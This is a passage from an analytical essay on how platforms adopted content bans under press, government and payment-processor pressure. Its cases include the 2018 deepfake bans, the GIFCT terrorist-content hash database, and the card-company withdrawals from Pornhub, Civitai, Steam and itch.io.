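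Motherboard's reporters then asked other companies whether they allowed the videos. The chat service Discord, the short-clip host Gfycat and Pornhub each announced a ban within hours of first hearing about the practice, according to Vice. Twitter suspended an account called @mydeepfakes the same day a reporter asked about it, and promised to suspend the original poster of any such video. Reddit had left Motherboard's repeated questions unanswered for 12 days.

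On 7 February 2018, Reddit split its single rule on involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors into two, and announced that it would ban whole communities devoted to either. It closed r/deepfakes at about one o'clock that afternoon, as Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports. It also closed r/CelebFakes, but left up several offshoots that did not show pornography. Some members had expected r/deepfakes to survive because its videos were stored on other sites, such as Gfycat. Others had already moved to new Discord channels and their own websites.

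The other companies responded to a reporter's questions within hours, while Reddit took 12 days. Counting from Motherboard's discovery in December, Reddit took about two months, and the hand-edited fakes had been on the site for years. The faster companies also had an easier job because they had to delete files or accounts, whereas Reddit had to close a community that had formed on its own site.

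### What could explain the bans

The companies gave up very little by imposing the bans. Microsoft received a few hundred complaints in half a year, which would hardly have burdened a company of its size. Pornhub banned a kind of video that was only a few weeks old. It gave up far more in 2020, when card companies withdrew and it deleted most of its library. Even r/deepfakes was tiny compared with Reddit as a whole, where Habib and Nithyanand counted 39 million people who posted or commented between January 2015 and April 2020.

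Lost revenue is therefore a poor explanation for Reddit's slowness in 2018. A better one seems to be its long-standing reluctance to police users, perhaps along with fear of a user backlash. Habib and Nithyanand describe how a platform may anger its users if it intervenes early, but may attract bad press and lose advertisers if it waits.

Most of the companies could also extend something they already did:

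| Company and date | What it already had | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, February 2015 | A ban on posting personal information | Removal of nude or sexual images posted without consent |
| Google, June 2015 | Removal of bank account numbers and signatures from search results | Removal of explicit images on the victim's request |
| Microsoft, July 2015 | General reporting tools | A dedicated page and removal worldwide |
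| Twitter, February 2018 | Its 2015 rule on intimate images | Suspension of accounts that post deepfakes |
| Reddit, February 2018 | Its 2015 rule on involuntary pornography | Closure of whole forums, including those for fakes |

Twitter's 2015 rule covered pictures "taken or distributed" without consent, wording that does not clearly include a computer-generated video. By 2018 the rule said "produced or distributed", and Vice's reporter thought deepfakes plainly fell under it. Twitter could answer her by quoting an existing rule.

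The timing suggests that these older rules mattered more in 2018 than any threat of legislation. In 2015, when a federal bill was in preparation, the companies took up to five months to follow one another. In 2018, most of them acted within about a week, although neither Vice nor the German broadcaster DW mentioned a pending law against deepfakes in their reports on the bans. However, 38 states had already criminalised revenge porn by July 2017, up from three before 2013, according to *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (Franks, 2016).

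C.A. Goldberg called the 2015 bans "contagious" and predicted that more companies would adopt them to stay competitive and win political favour. The sequence fits that description, and Moreno was pleased that Twitter had followed Reddit so soon. But Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all belonged to Harris's working group. They may have been responding to the same officials and campaigners, in which case they would have acted even without Reddit's example. Reddit does not appear on the group's published list of members, so the group is less likely to explain its ban, which came first.

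It is unclear whether Reddit adopted its 2015 rule because of its new chief executive or because of other events that winter. Between September 2014 and the end of February 2015, Reddit changed its leadership, the Federal Trade Commission took its first revenge porn case, Harris convened her task force, and England and Wales made revenge porn a crime. Any of these could have been decisive. Scandal alone was not enough, because Reddit left its policy unchanged for months after the scandal of 2014.

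Examining many decisions together gives a better test, though the best available study concerns a different rule. Habib and Nithyanand studied 120 subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined (hid behind a warning) for hateful or abusive content between 2015 and 2020. They used Google software to estimate the share of toxic posts in each subreddit, and searched US news sites for critical articles published before Reddit acted. They then paired each subreddit with an equally toxic one that Reddit had left alone. The banned or quarantined subreddits scored nearly three times as high on the measure of bad press.

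The two researchers also estimated how much of the link between toxicity and punishment was due to press coverage. Among the 3,000 most active forums, a one-point rise in toxicity raised the odds of punishment by 4% directly, and by a further 14% through the critical coverage that tended to follow. They conclude that Reddit moderated in reaction to the media. Other causes are possible, since only 43 of the 120 forums had received any press coverage before Reddit acted. Journalists and Reddit's staff may also have noticed the same warning signs independently, which would produce a similar pattern even if the press had no influence.

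Companies that faced the same questions and did nothing are also largely missing from the record, because bans are announced and reported, while a company that ignores a reporter may leave no trace. To estimate fairly how often press attention works, we would need a list of every company that reporters contacted, including those that never replied.

### Whether the motive matters

Some Reddit users doubted that the company was acting on principle when it banned deepfake porn in 2018. One wrote that it had obviously started enforcing its rules because of the attention, "which is fine, but they should just say it", according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018). Another pointed out that the site still allowed videos of people being murdered.

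For a victim, the result of a ban can matter far more than the platform's reason for it. One commenter on Google's announcement described two years of living with videos of a sexual assault in search results and called the new policy "life-changing". Franks knew that Reddit's 2015 rule left the burden on victims, but told CNNMoney that "compared to how things were before, this is still really good". Citron made a related point in Stanford CIS's *With The New Reddit Ban, Revenge Porn Loses Another Battle*. The celebrities of 2014 had lawyers to search through thousands of pictures and demand their removal, so a general rule helped people without lawyers most.

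Habib and Nithyanand offer some support for this view. The forums that Reddit punished after bad press responded no differently from those it punished without bad press. But critical coverage increased the problematic activity linked to a forum, inside it and elsewhere on Reddit. A company that waits for bad press before acting may therefore let the harm grow.

A company that responds to press attention will also tend to overlook harms that reporters have not noticed. Reddit banned involuntary pornography in March 2015 but left r/CelebFakes open for almost three more years. The women whose faces appeared there had much the same complaint as the victims of deepfakes, but Reddit closed the forum only after journalists became interested in deepfakes, which were made with a newer technique.

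## Terrorist content from 2015: removal under threat of legislation

Governments pressed the platforms much harder over terrorist propaganda than over revenge porn or deepfakes. European governments could turn their demands into law, but American politicians had less leverage. In 2008 Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube take down hundreds of al-Qaeda training videos. YouTube removed 80 under its own rules and left many others up. Congress could hardly have forced it to do more, because the First Amendment protects most extremist speech short of direct incitement to violence. *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (Citron, 2018) contrasts this episode with the concessions that YouTube and its rivals made to European officials in 2016.

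### The attacks of 2015 and the code of conduct

In January 2015 gunmen killed 12 people in an attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. President François Hollande called for a law making platforms criminally liable for their users' extremist posts, and his interior minister met technology executives in Silicon Valley. Several companies agreed only to keep removing terrorist material. Pressure increased after the Islamic State group (ISIS) attacked Paris that November. On 3 December the European Commission, the EU's executive body, launched the EU Internet Forum, where officials and the police agency Europol met Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The Commission described the arrangement as voluntary but wanted "swift results". ISIS bombed Brussels less than four months later.

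The companies also had reasons of their own to cooperate. In *Fighting Terror with Tech*, Fink and Saltman (2025) write that al-Qaeda had passed its propaganda through trusted networks, whereas ISIS recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook, Tumblr and Reddit. A recruiter might approach someone on a large site and then move the conversation to a smaller one, so no company could follow the recruitment alone. Fink and Saltman work for the industry body that grew out of these meetings, but they too describe mounting government pressure in 2016.

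Platforms were already removing a great deal at the request of the police. Between 2010 and 2015, they removed 249,091 items at the request of one British police unit, according to Citron, and officials said the companies were so cooperative that formal notices were unnecessary. Europol set up a similar unit in 2015, and companies took down 91% of what it reported. After the attacks, politicians therefore mostly wanted removal to be faster and more systematic.

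Twitter had to change its approach more than the other platforms, as one of its executives had called it "the free speech wing of the free speech party" in 2012. Between February and August 2016, it suspended 235,000 accounts and enlarged the teams that reviewed extremist posts, according to RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016). The figure shows that Twitter put real effort into enforcement, but it doesn't measure how many suspended users returned under new names.

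On 31 May 2016 the four companies agreed with the Commission on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which carried no penalties. They promised to prohibit incitement to violence or hatred against protected groups, to review reports within 24 hours, and to remove content that broke their own terms of service. The Commission negotiated the code in the same forum as its demands on terrorism. It kept civil liberties groups out of the negotiations, and two of them, European Digital Rights and Access Now, withdrew from the forum in protest.

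The Commission checked whether the companies kept their word, whereas Responsible Care did not require checks by anyone outside the chemical industry. Over six weeks, 12 organisations reported posts they considered hateful and recorded how the companies responded. The companies reviewed 40% of the reports within a day and removed 28% of the posts. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, warned that the companies would have to move quickly to convince her that "the non-legislative approach can work".

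A removal rate of 28% may overstate the companies' neglect. They removed about 60% of what some of the organisations reported but only 5% of what others reported, so the organisations probably disagreed about what hate speech was. In later rounds of testing, the companies removed a much larger share.

### How the shared database works

Officials and campaigners had also suggested a joint database of known terrorist images, modelled on the one used against child abuse. In June 2016 technology executives opposed this, pointing out that there was no agreed definition of "terrorist" material. They also worried that governments would use the database to silence critics. As late as 30 November the Global Network Initiative, a group that included Facebook, Google and Microsoft, objected to governments pressing companies to change their terms of service.

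Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database on 5 December 2016, one day before the Commission published the companies' poor test results. Citron is sure that they chose the date to soften the criticism. She has no internal document to prove it, but the companies probably knew the report was coming, and they had rejected the idea only six months earlier. They did address their earlier doubts by restricting the database to the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos.

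The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database, explains the procedure in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). With YouTube and Dropbox as examples, it works like this:

1. YouTube finds a video on its site that breaks its rules on terrorism.
2. YouTube computes a hash of the video. If the video fits the categories that the members have agreed on, YouTube adds the hash to the database with a label such as "glorification of terrorist acts". It shares no information about the user.
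3. Somebody uploads a copy to Dropbox. Dropbox computes a hash of the new file and compares it with the database.
4. If the hashes match, Dropbox flags the file for a human reviewer.
5. The reviewer confirms the match, and Dropbox decides under its own policies what to do with the file.

Each company has decided for itself from the beginning whether to remove a matching file. When the companies announced the database, *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that they would not remove matching files automatically. A company can't check the list in advance, because it can't see what a hash stands for until a matching file turns up on its own service. Members can comment on each other's hashes, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any comments.

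The same four companies founded the forum on 26 June 2017. *Four Tech Giants Team Up to Fight Terrorism* (Huddleston, 2017) quotes their aim of making their services "hostile to terrorists and violent extremists". Earlier that month, after further attacks in Britain, Prime Minister Theresa May and President Emmanuel Macron had threatened to fine companies that left extremist propaganda online. Facebook described its use of AI against such material on 15 June, and Google published a four-part plan on 18 June. On 30 June, four days after the forum was founded, the German parliament passed a law with heavy fines.

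### What the number of hashes measures

The forum has usually reported its progress as a number of hashes. The figures below come from GIFCT's published chronology, its *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2018), its *Transparency Report* (2019) and its report for 2025.

| Date | Hashes | Companies or services using the database |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 40,000 | 11 |
| June 2018 | 88,000 | 13 |
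| July 2019 | More than 200,000 | 13 |
| End of 2025 | About 2.4 million | 23 named, some still connecting to it |

The database began with the four founders, and the number of participants had more than tripled by the middle of 2018. But two of the nine newcomers, Instagram and LinkedIn, already belonged to the founders Facebook and Microsoft, respectively.

The number of hashes is a poor measure of how much harm the database prevents. A hash that blocks a million uploads counts the same as one that never matches anything. The total also depends on how often people alter a file. The 2.4 million hashes represent only about 408,000 distinct items. Material from a single attack, a filmed killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the database. To estimate the effect, we would need to know how many uploads matched, what each company did about them, and how many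 people saw the material before the company acted. The founders nevertheless set targets of 100,000 hashes by the end of 2018 and 200,000 a year later.

After the forum held an online seminar about the database, the Counter Extremism Project, an American campaign group, complained in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that the companies had never disclosed how much material they had found, blocked or removed with their hashes. It quoted a case study that the forum had circulated, according to which members who find a match "are not even required to take action". The group concluded that the forum might be a minimal attempt to placate legislators and that only regulation would work.

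The same case study described how the text-sharing site JustPaste.it, which had one employee, connected to the database in about a month with Facebook's help. The Counter Extremism Project took this as proof that a legal duty to remove terrorist content would not crush small companies. One site with free engineering support from Facebook is weak evidence. The group also had an interest in the matter, because it had helped develop its own hashing system, which the large companies had declined to use.

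The companies publicly answered such doubts by saying that they were "significantly disrupting terrorist activity online". In their June 2018 update, they cited workshops for more than 70 smaller companies and a trial in which Twitter alerted other services to 4,734 links to suspect material. A year later, GIFCT explained that it let each member decide how to use the hashes because companies differ in their definitions of terrorism, their services and their staffing. This is a reasonable defence of the database's design, but neither document gives the number of uploads the members blocked.

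The enforcement gap remained in 2022, when a gunman broadcast a massacre at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. In *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, New Public noted that the system alerted members to a match but set no standard for how fast they should act. New Public also suspected that membership gave companies "a convenient excuse", because they could cite it as proof that they had met their responsibilities.

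### From promises to law

If the companies hoped to prevent legislation, as the pre-emption model predicts, they only delayed it. Germany was the first to legislate, with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017. The act required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and networks that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to €50 million. It applied only to speech that German criminal law already prohibited.

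On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after they had reached the site. The shared database was badly prepared for the attack because its founders had limited it to groups on the United Nations sanctions list, which covered al-Qaeda and ISIS. They made an exception for the video, and within 48 hours members had shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions.

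Two months later President Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The forum's founders signed it. According to GIFCT, they also accepted a nine-point plan that covered their terms of use, live-streaming, transparency reports and a shared crisis procedure. The Call was another voluntary commitment, but it led the forum to introduce a protocol for attacks that the perpetrators film and, in 2020, to become an independent non-profit with a full-time director.

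In 2021 the EU replaced part of this voluntary system with a regulation that has applied since June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a service to remove a specific item of terrorist content, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour. National authorities can fine a company that persistently ignores such orders up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation protects material published for journalism, education, art or research. Both the company and the person who posted the item can challenge an order in court.

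These orders cover only items an authority has identified. Companies still find most terrorist material using their own rules and software, so the database remained useful after the law passed. But five years after the companies signed the code of conduct, the EU no longer relied on their voluntary cooperation for the most urgent removals.

### Whether governments compelled the rules

No law required the code or the database when the companies announced them. Citron argues that they were still "the product of government coercion". She writes that European threats were credible because European courts allow far more restrictions on speech than American courts do, and some EU countries had already banned hate speech. The companies knew that strict laws could make hosting users' posts prohibitively expensive.

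She supports this with a comparison to revenge porn. Campaigners had been asking platforms to ban it since at least 2011, but they could only mobilise public opinion, and most platforms took until 2015 to agree. With terrorism, the companies signed a code within six months of the first meeting of the EU Internet Forum. The contrast holds, but it is less clear than she suggests, because prosecutors and a state attorney general were also pressing the companies over revenge porn in 2015, and the terrorist attacks would have alarmed managers even if ministers had said nothing.

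Citron maintains that the companies were not trying to please advertisers, which is plausible for 2016. But in March 2017 AT&T and Johnson & Johnson withdrew their advertising from YouTube amid concern about hate speech, and Google's plan that June included removing advertisements from objectionable videos. By the time the companies founded the forum, fear of regulation was no longer separable from fear of losing revenue.

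Citron's larger worry is "censorship creep", by which she means that rules adopted for one kind of speech gradually spread to others. She expects three things to encourage it:

- **Vague definitions.** Incitement to hatred could be stretched to cover criticism of the Catholic Church for concealing child abuse.
- **Worldwide deletion.** A national court can usually block a post only in its own country, whereas a company that enforces its terms of service removes the post everywhere.
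- **Secrecy.** Outsiders can't easily see what a company has removed or why.

Citron observes that hash matching works well against child abuse images because possessing them is illegal in any setting. But an execution video may be propaganda on one page and part of a news report on another.

She wrote that the spread had already begun, since Jourová had criticised the companies over "online radicalisation" and "fake news" as well as illegal hate speech. This shows that officials' demands expanded, but not that companies removed legitimate speech as a result. Many of her examples describe what could happen.

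The database has widened since then. After Christchurch, it began to include perpetrators' footage of their attacks, whatever their ideology. In 2021 the forum added attackers' manifestos. Endicott's *Microsoft, Facebook, and other tech giants work together to battle extremist groups* reports that it also added several far-right groups. These additions all concern political violence, and they corrected a list that had covered only Islamist groups. The labels on the hashes support Citron's concern more than this expansion does. In 2019, members had marked 85.5% of the hashes as glorification of terrorism, a category that depends heavily on context, and only 0.4% as imminent threats.

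Citron and the Counter Extremism Project therefore disagree about the last step of the procedure. The Project would require companies to remove what the database identifies. Citron wants a person at each company to decide separately, which she considers one of the few protections against deleting news and dissent across the whole internet at once. She would also add clearer definitions, more transparency and an ombudsman.

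### The forum in 2025 and 2026

The forum had 39 members at the end of 2025, including TikTok, which joined that year, and GIFCT (2026) counted 44 in November 2026. Applicants must publish a ban on terrorist activity, handle reports and appeals, and issue regular transparency reports. Three platforms produced their first such report in 2025 while working with the forum's advisers, so the entry conditions seem to change some companies' behaviour. GIFCT's *Membership* also advertises that joining improves a company's "credibility with policymakers, users, and civil society".

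GIFCT's crisis work has also increased. In 2025 it enabled members to share hashes of attackers' own footage after two attacks, one in Finland and one in Russia. According to its *News & Updates*, it did so five times between 18 September and 21 October 2026 alone, in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia.

Anthropic joined the forum in 2025 and is one of several members that provide AI services. The forum does not list Anthropic among the users of the database, which mainly serves companies that host files uploaded by the public.

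Three of the four founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, still sit on the board with two elected members, Discord and Twitch, and Meta is the chair for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. The fourth founder, X (formerly Twitter), left in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", according to GIFCT. X could leave without legal penalty, but it must still obey one-hour removal orders in the EU.

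## What changed when card companies withdrew

Card companies, unlike governments, can act against a website without a law. Pornhub lost Visa and Mastercard in December 2020, and Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, lost its card processor in May 2025. We can compare what each site allowed before and after. Newspapers, campaigners and legislators were also pressing both sites, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of losing card payments. But the order of events narrows the possible explanations.

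### Pornhub in December 2020

Until that month, anyone could upload a video to Pornhub without proving who they were or that the people in it were consenting adults, and anyone could download a copy. The Federal Trade Commission and the state of Utah describe this system in their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against Pornhub's owner, Aylo, formerly MindGeek. The company's free sites gained more than 12 million videos in 2020.

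On 4 December 2020, *The New York Times* published "The Children of Pornhub", in which the columnist Nicholas Kristof accused Pornhub of showing rape and child sexual abuse. The dates and figures below come from Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020), SiliconANGLE's *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos* (2020) and BuzzFeed News.

| Date in December 2020 | Event |
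|---|---|
| 4 | Kristof's column appears |
| 8 | Pornhub announces a ban on uploads by unverified users and restricts downloads |
| 10 | Mastercard ends the use of its cards on Pornhub, and Visa suspends its own before finishing its investigation |
| 13 | A search of the site still finds about 13.5 million videos |
| 14 | Pornhub suspends every video from an unverified uploader, leaving 2.9 million |

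Pornhub's rules of 8 December limited what unverified users could upload but left their existing videos up. It removed those videos, nearly 80% of its searchable total, only after the card companies withdrew. The simplest reading is that bad press was enough to make Pornhub limit new uploads, but that it took the loss of card payments to make it give up so much of its existing content.

The dates also fit other explanations. Pornhub described the removal as "part of our policy to ban unverified uploaders", so managers may have decided on it by 8 December and needed a few more days to carry it out. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the FTC complaint describes compliance staff discussing around 2020 how to purge unverified content.

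We cannot attribute the rules Pornhub announced on 8 December to the newspaper alone, either. When Mastercard withdrew, it referred to an investigation "over the past several days", which had probably begun before that announcement. The FTC also alleges that card processors had threatened MindGeek during 2020 with massive fines and permanent termination, and that its compliance staff began trying to police illegal material only after those threats. To separate the effect of the press from that of the card companies, we would need a similar site that received the same coverage but could still accept card payments.

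A company can comply with a payment processor's threat very narrowly. The FTC alleges that after a processor threatened a fine over a professional studio's channel that featured brutality, the company removed the channel from Pornhub and its premium version but left the same videos on its other sites.

The December 2020 removal covered all of MindGeek's sites, but it was a suspension. Behr reported in *Pornhub Culls Millions of Videos Over Illegal Content* that the company planned to begin reviewing the videos in 2021 and had not said it would delete them permanently. Verification did not rule out abuse either. BuzzFeed News pointed out that Girls Do Porn, a studio later charged with sex trafficking, had remained an official content partner while women were suing the studio for fraud.

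Pornhub complained that card companies had singled it out because it was an adult site. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found 118 cases of child abuse material on Pornhub in three years, whereas Facebook had reported 84 million instances on its own service. The comparison is weak because the foundation was an outside body, while Facebook was reporting on itself. Still, card companies did not withdraw from Facebook, so the amount of illegal material alone can't explain which companies they punish.

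The stricter upload rule has lasted. In its 2025 complaint, the FTC described a requirement, in force since December 2020, that people prove their identity with government documents before uploading. Pornhub kept the rule even though Visa had not restored card payments on the site by August 2022. MindGeek's subscription revenue fell from more than $350 million in 2020 to more than $250 million in 2021. The fall is consistent with serious damage from the card withdrawal, although the removal of so many videos may also have driven customers away. Some performers told BuzzFeed News that the card companies' decision had halved their income.

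### Why card companies act

Visa and Mastercard had known of complaints about Pornhub for some time. PayPal stopped serving MindGeek in November 2019, and campaigners sent Visa letters and emails describing child abuse videos. Visa replied that a "neutral stance under the law is vital for the free flow of commerce". This account comes from the lawsuit that Serena Fleites, whose story Kristof had told, filed against MindGeek and Visa in June 2021. In 2014, when she was 13, her boyfriend pressured her into making a sexual video and posted it on Pornhub without her knowledge.

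Visa asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had no power over how MindGeek ran its websites. Judge Cormac Carney disagreed in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss* (2022). He pointed to the 10 million videos that disappeared after Visa suspended its service, and wrote that Visa "quite literally did force MindGeek to operate differently". He also cited former employees' allegation that MindGeek constantly worried about losing Visa and chose its content accordingly.

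Carney relied on the same sequence of dates, and a judge at this stage must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so his conclusion is not independent evidence about what caused the removal. But the ruling showed Visa that its power over a merchant could be a reason to hold it responsible for the merchant's conduct.

Carney let Fleites pursue a claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to profit from sex trafficking, which federal law defines broadly enough to cover some child abuse videos. He rejected a separate claim that Visa had itself knowingly benefited from a trafficking venture. Vice reported that he found "no basis for claiming Visa directly participated" in the ventures that had harmed her. A lawsuit like this also burdens a company well before a verdict. *Visa Must Face Lawsuit from Sex Trafficking Survivor, Judge Rules*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation,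 an American campaign group, explains that Fleites could now demand documents and testimony from Visa.

Visa's response is the clearest evidence that legal risk affects its decisions. It had suspended card payments on Pornhub in 2020 but still handled payments for TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising business. Within days of the ruling, it suspended TrafficJunky too. Visa's chief executive said in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* that the company strongly disagreed with the ruling but was acting because of the "new uncertainty" it had created. Mastercard also cut off TrafficJunky in 2022, according to Payments Dive.

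The case is still open. On 9 July 2026 another judge, Wesley Hsu, refused to dismiss the claims under trafficking law and California's unfair competition law, but permanently dismissed a claim of civil conspiracy under general state law. *Court*, McGrady's (2026) report for the adult-industry publication AVN, quotes his finding that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a conspiracy under the trafficking statute. Visa is also a defendant in 14 related cases. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports that Hsu, also on 9 July, dismissed the claims against the hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company.

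No court has yet found Visa liable. Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal* reported that the companies behind Pornhub have agreed to pay $120 million to settle claims by victims in California and Alabama, and that a judge has given the deal preliminary approval.

Card networks also have rules to protect their brands, which can matter even when a purchase is legal. Campaigners use both concerns. NCOSE had met Visa and Mastercard earlier in 2020 to ask them to leave Pornhub, and was "grateful" when they did. But neither company acted until Kristof's column had made Pornhub prominent in the debate about child abuse, so campaigners may have helped prepare the decision without being able to force it.

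### Civitai in 2025

Civitai mainly hosts files that people download to make their own pictures. Many are LoRAs, small add-ons that let an existing image model generate a particular style, object or person. A user can make a LoRA of a real woman from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a powerful home computer. Anyone who downloads the file can then generate as many pictures of her as they like without the pictures passing through any website.

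Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how common such files had become by the end of 2024. They found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 2,083 deepfake models they checked in more detail on Civitai and a rival site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

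These figures do not measure how many sexual images people made. Most of the models had no openly sexual tag, although 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai's rules banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could therefore advertise a model with a clothed photograph, and whoever downloaded it could use it to make sexual images.

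Civitai also let users pay each other for custom work through "bounties", funded with Buzz, the site's own currency. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. A language model sorted the requests by theme, and a person checked the suspected deepfakes. The check confirmed 323 requests for images or models of real people, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but the researchers could not see what buyers did with a model afterwards.

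In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, but users kept posting them. The site also had a notice reminding users that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58% of the sexual ones, though the second figure is imprecise because it rests on just 24 requests. Still, nine months before it lost card payments, Civitai already had a rule against part of this trade and was enforcing it badly.

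Payment companies then began pressing for changes. In April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site also stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai did not yet remove the models.

These concessions did not save Civitai's card service. The company announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would leave on 23 May, but the processor left a day early, without warning. Civitai explained that some payment companies consider AI image sites high-risk, especially when they allow user-made sexual content, "even when it's legal and moderated". When users asked why it did not undo the April changes, Civitai replied that specialist processors had required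 those changes before they would begin talks.

Two days after that notice, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent pictures and fan art such as Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said that Civitai had to complete it that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed.

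The new laws may have influenced the timing, but they do not explain a ban this broad, because the Take It Down Act concerns intimate images and Civitai removed harmless ones as well. The one-week deadline came from the prospective payment partners. Civitai had some reason to blame outsiders for the removal of popular content, but its account fits the order of events. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, also counts 404 Media's own investigations of the site among the pressures.

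Pornhub and Civitai were in different positions when they made their largest removals. Pornhub had just lost two card networks that almost every merchant needs. Civitai had lost one processor and offered the ban in the hope of attracting another. It was also preparing to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and told users it had "months of runway". A supplier can evidently get a company to adopt a costly rule even when the company is not about to fail.

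### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before removing them. Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, when the payment companies' demands became known. They later uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models and data, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

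The 5,000 files the archivists saved equal about one in seven of the models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months before. The true share could be higher, since nobody can count private copies or uploads to sites that reporters didn't check. The share is also a poor measure of use. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, those files could account for most of the earlier downloads.

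Hugging Face already had a stricter written rule than Civitai's original one. It prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, as Hawkins and colleagues noted. In their sample from late 2024, they found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. Archivists were able to move thousands of models to Hugging Face even though its rules banned them.

Payment pressure followed some of the content to another site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai with a tool for importing models from it, switched off the tool in July 2025 and "temporarily" restricted both pornography and models of celebrities. The article quoted a statement in which Tensor.Art blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations". Card companies could put pressure on Tensor.Art,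 but they have much less influence over volunteers who share files for free.

Some of the trade also stayed on Civitai. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* cited *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that deepfake requests and responses were still available there. The ban made the models harder to find and sell, but users had already downloaded them 14.9 million times, and websites cannot delete those copies.

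### Steam and itch.io

The cases of the video game shops Steam and itch.io test whether payment pressure stays within its original purpose. On 11 July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, sent an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group claimed, based on labels users had attached, that there were hundreds of such games. 404 Media reported in *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* that it asked the letter's co-signatories whether they had tried to verify this, and received no answer.

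Four days later Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content". 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reported that developers now had to meet the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, so the limits depended on companies outside the games business. Later that month itch.io hid its adult games from search.

Itch.io hid more than the campaigners had asked for. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, a teacher in New York University's games programme said that the site's search engine no longer found any game flagged as sensitive, including games about difficult subjects that had no sexual content. Itch.io, which has a small staff, admitted that it had "limited ability to push back" compared with Steam's owner, Valve, according to PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'*. Itch.io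 soon began to restore free adult games, which did not need a payment company.

Mastercard denied responsibility. It said it had not evaluated any game, according to Gameranx, and wrote in a statement that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve, however, told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly but had contacted payment processors and their banks. Valve said it had told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to sell games that were legal to sell. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) reports that the processors rejected this, citing Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

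Both statements could be true. Mastercard may never have asked for a particular game to be removed, while the banks and processors, which risk fines for breaking its rules, interpreted those rules as strictly as they could. A developer then has nobody to appeal to, because the shop blames the processor, the processor cites the network, and the network denies having made the decision.

The games case was similar to the earlier ones in speed, but the harm at stake was different. Kristof's column concerned recordings of real children and of people who had not consented, and Civitai's models depicted real women. The games were fiction, and Valve maintained that they were legal. Payment pressure still led to their removal, which suggests that the content it can remove depends at least as much on what embarrasses a card company as on what the law prohibits.

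### Whether payment companies should set the rules

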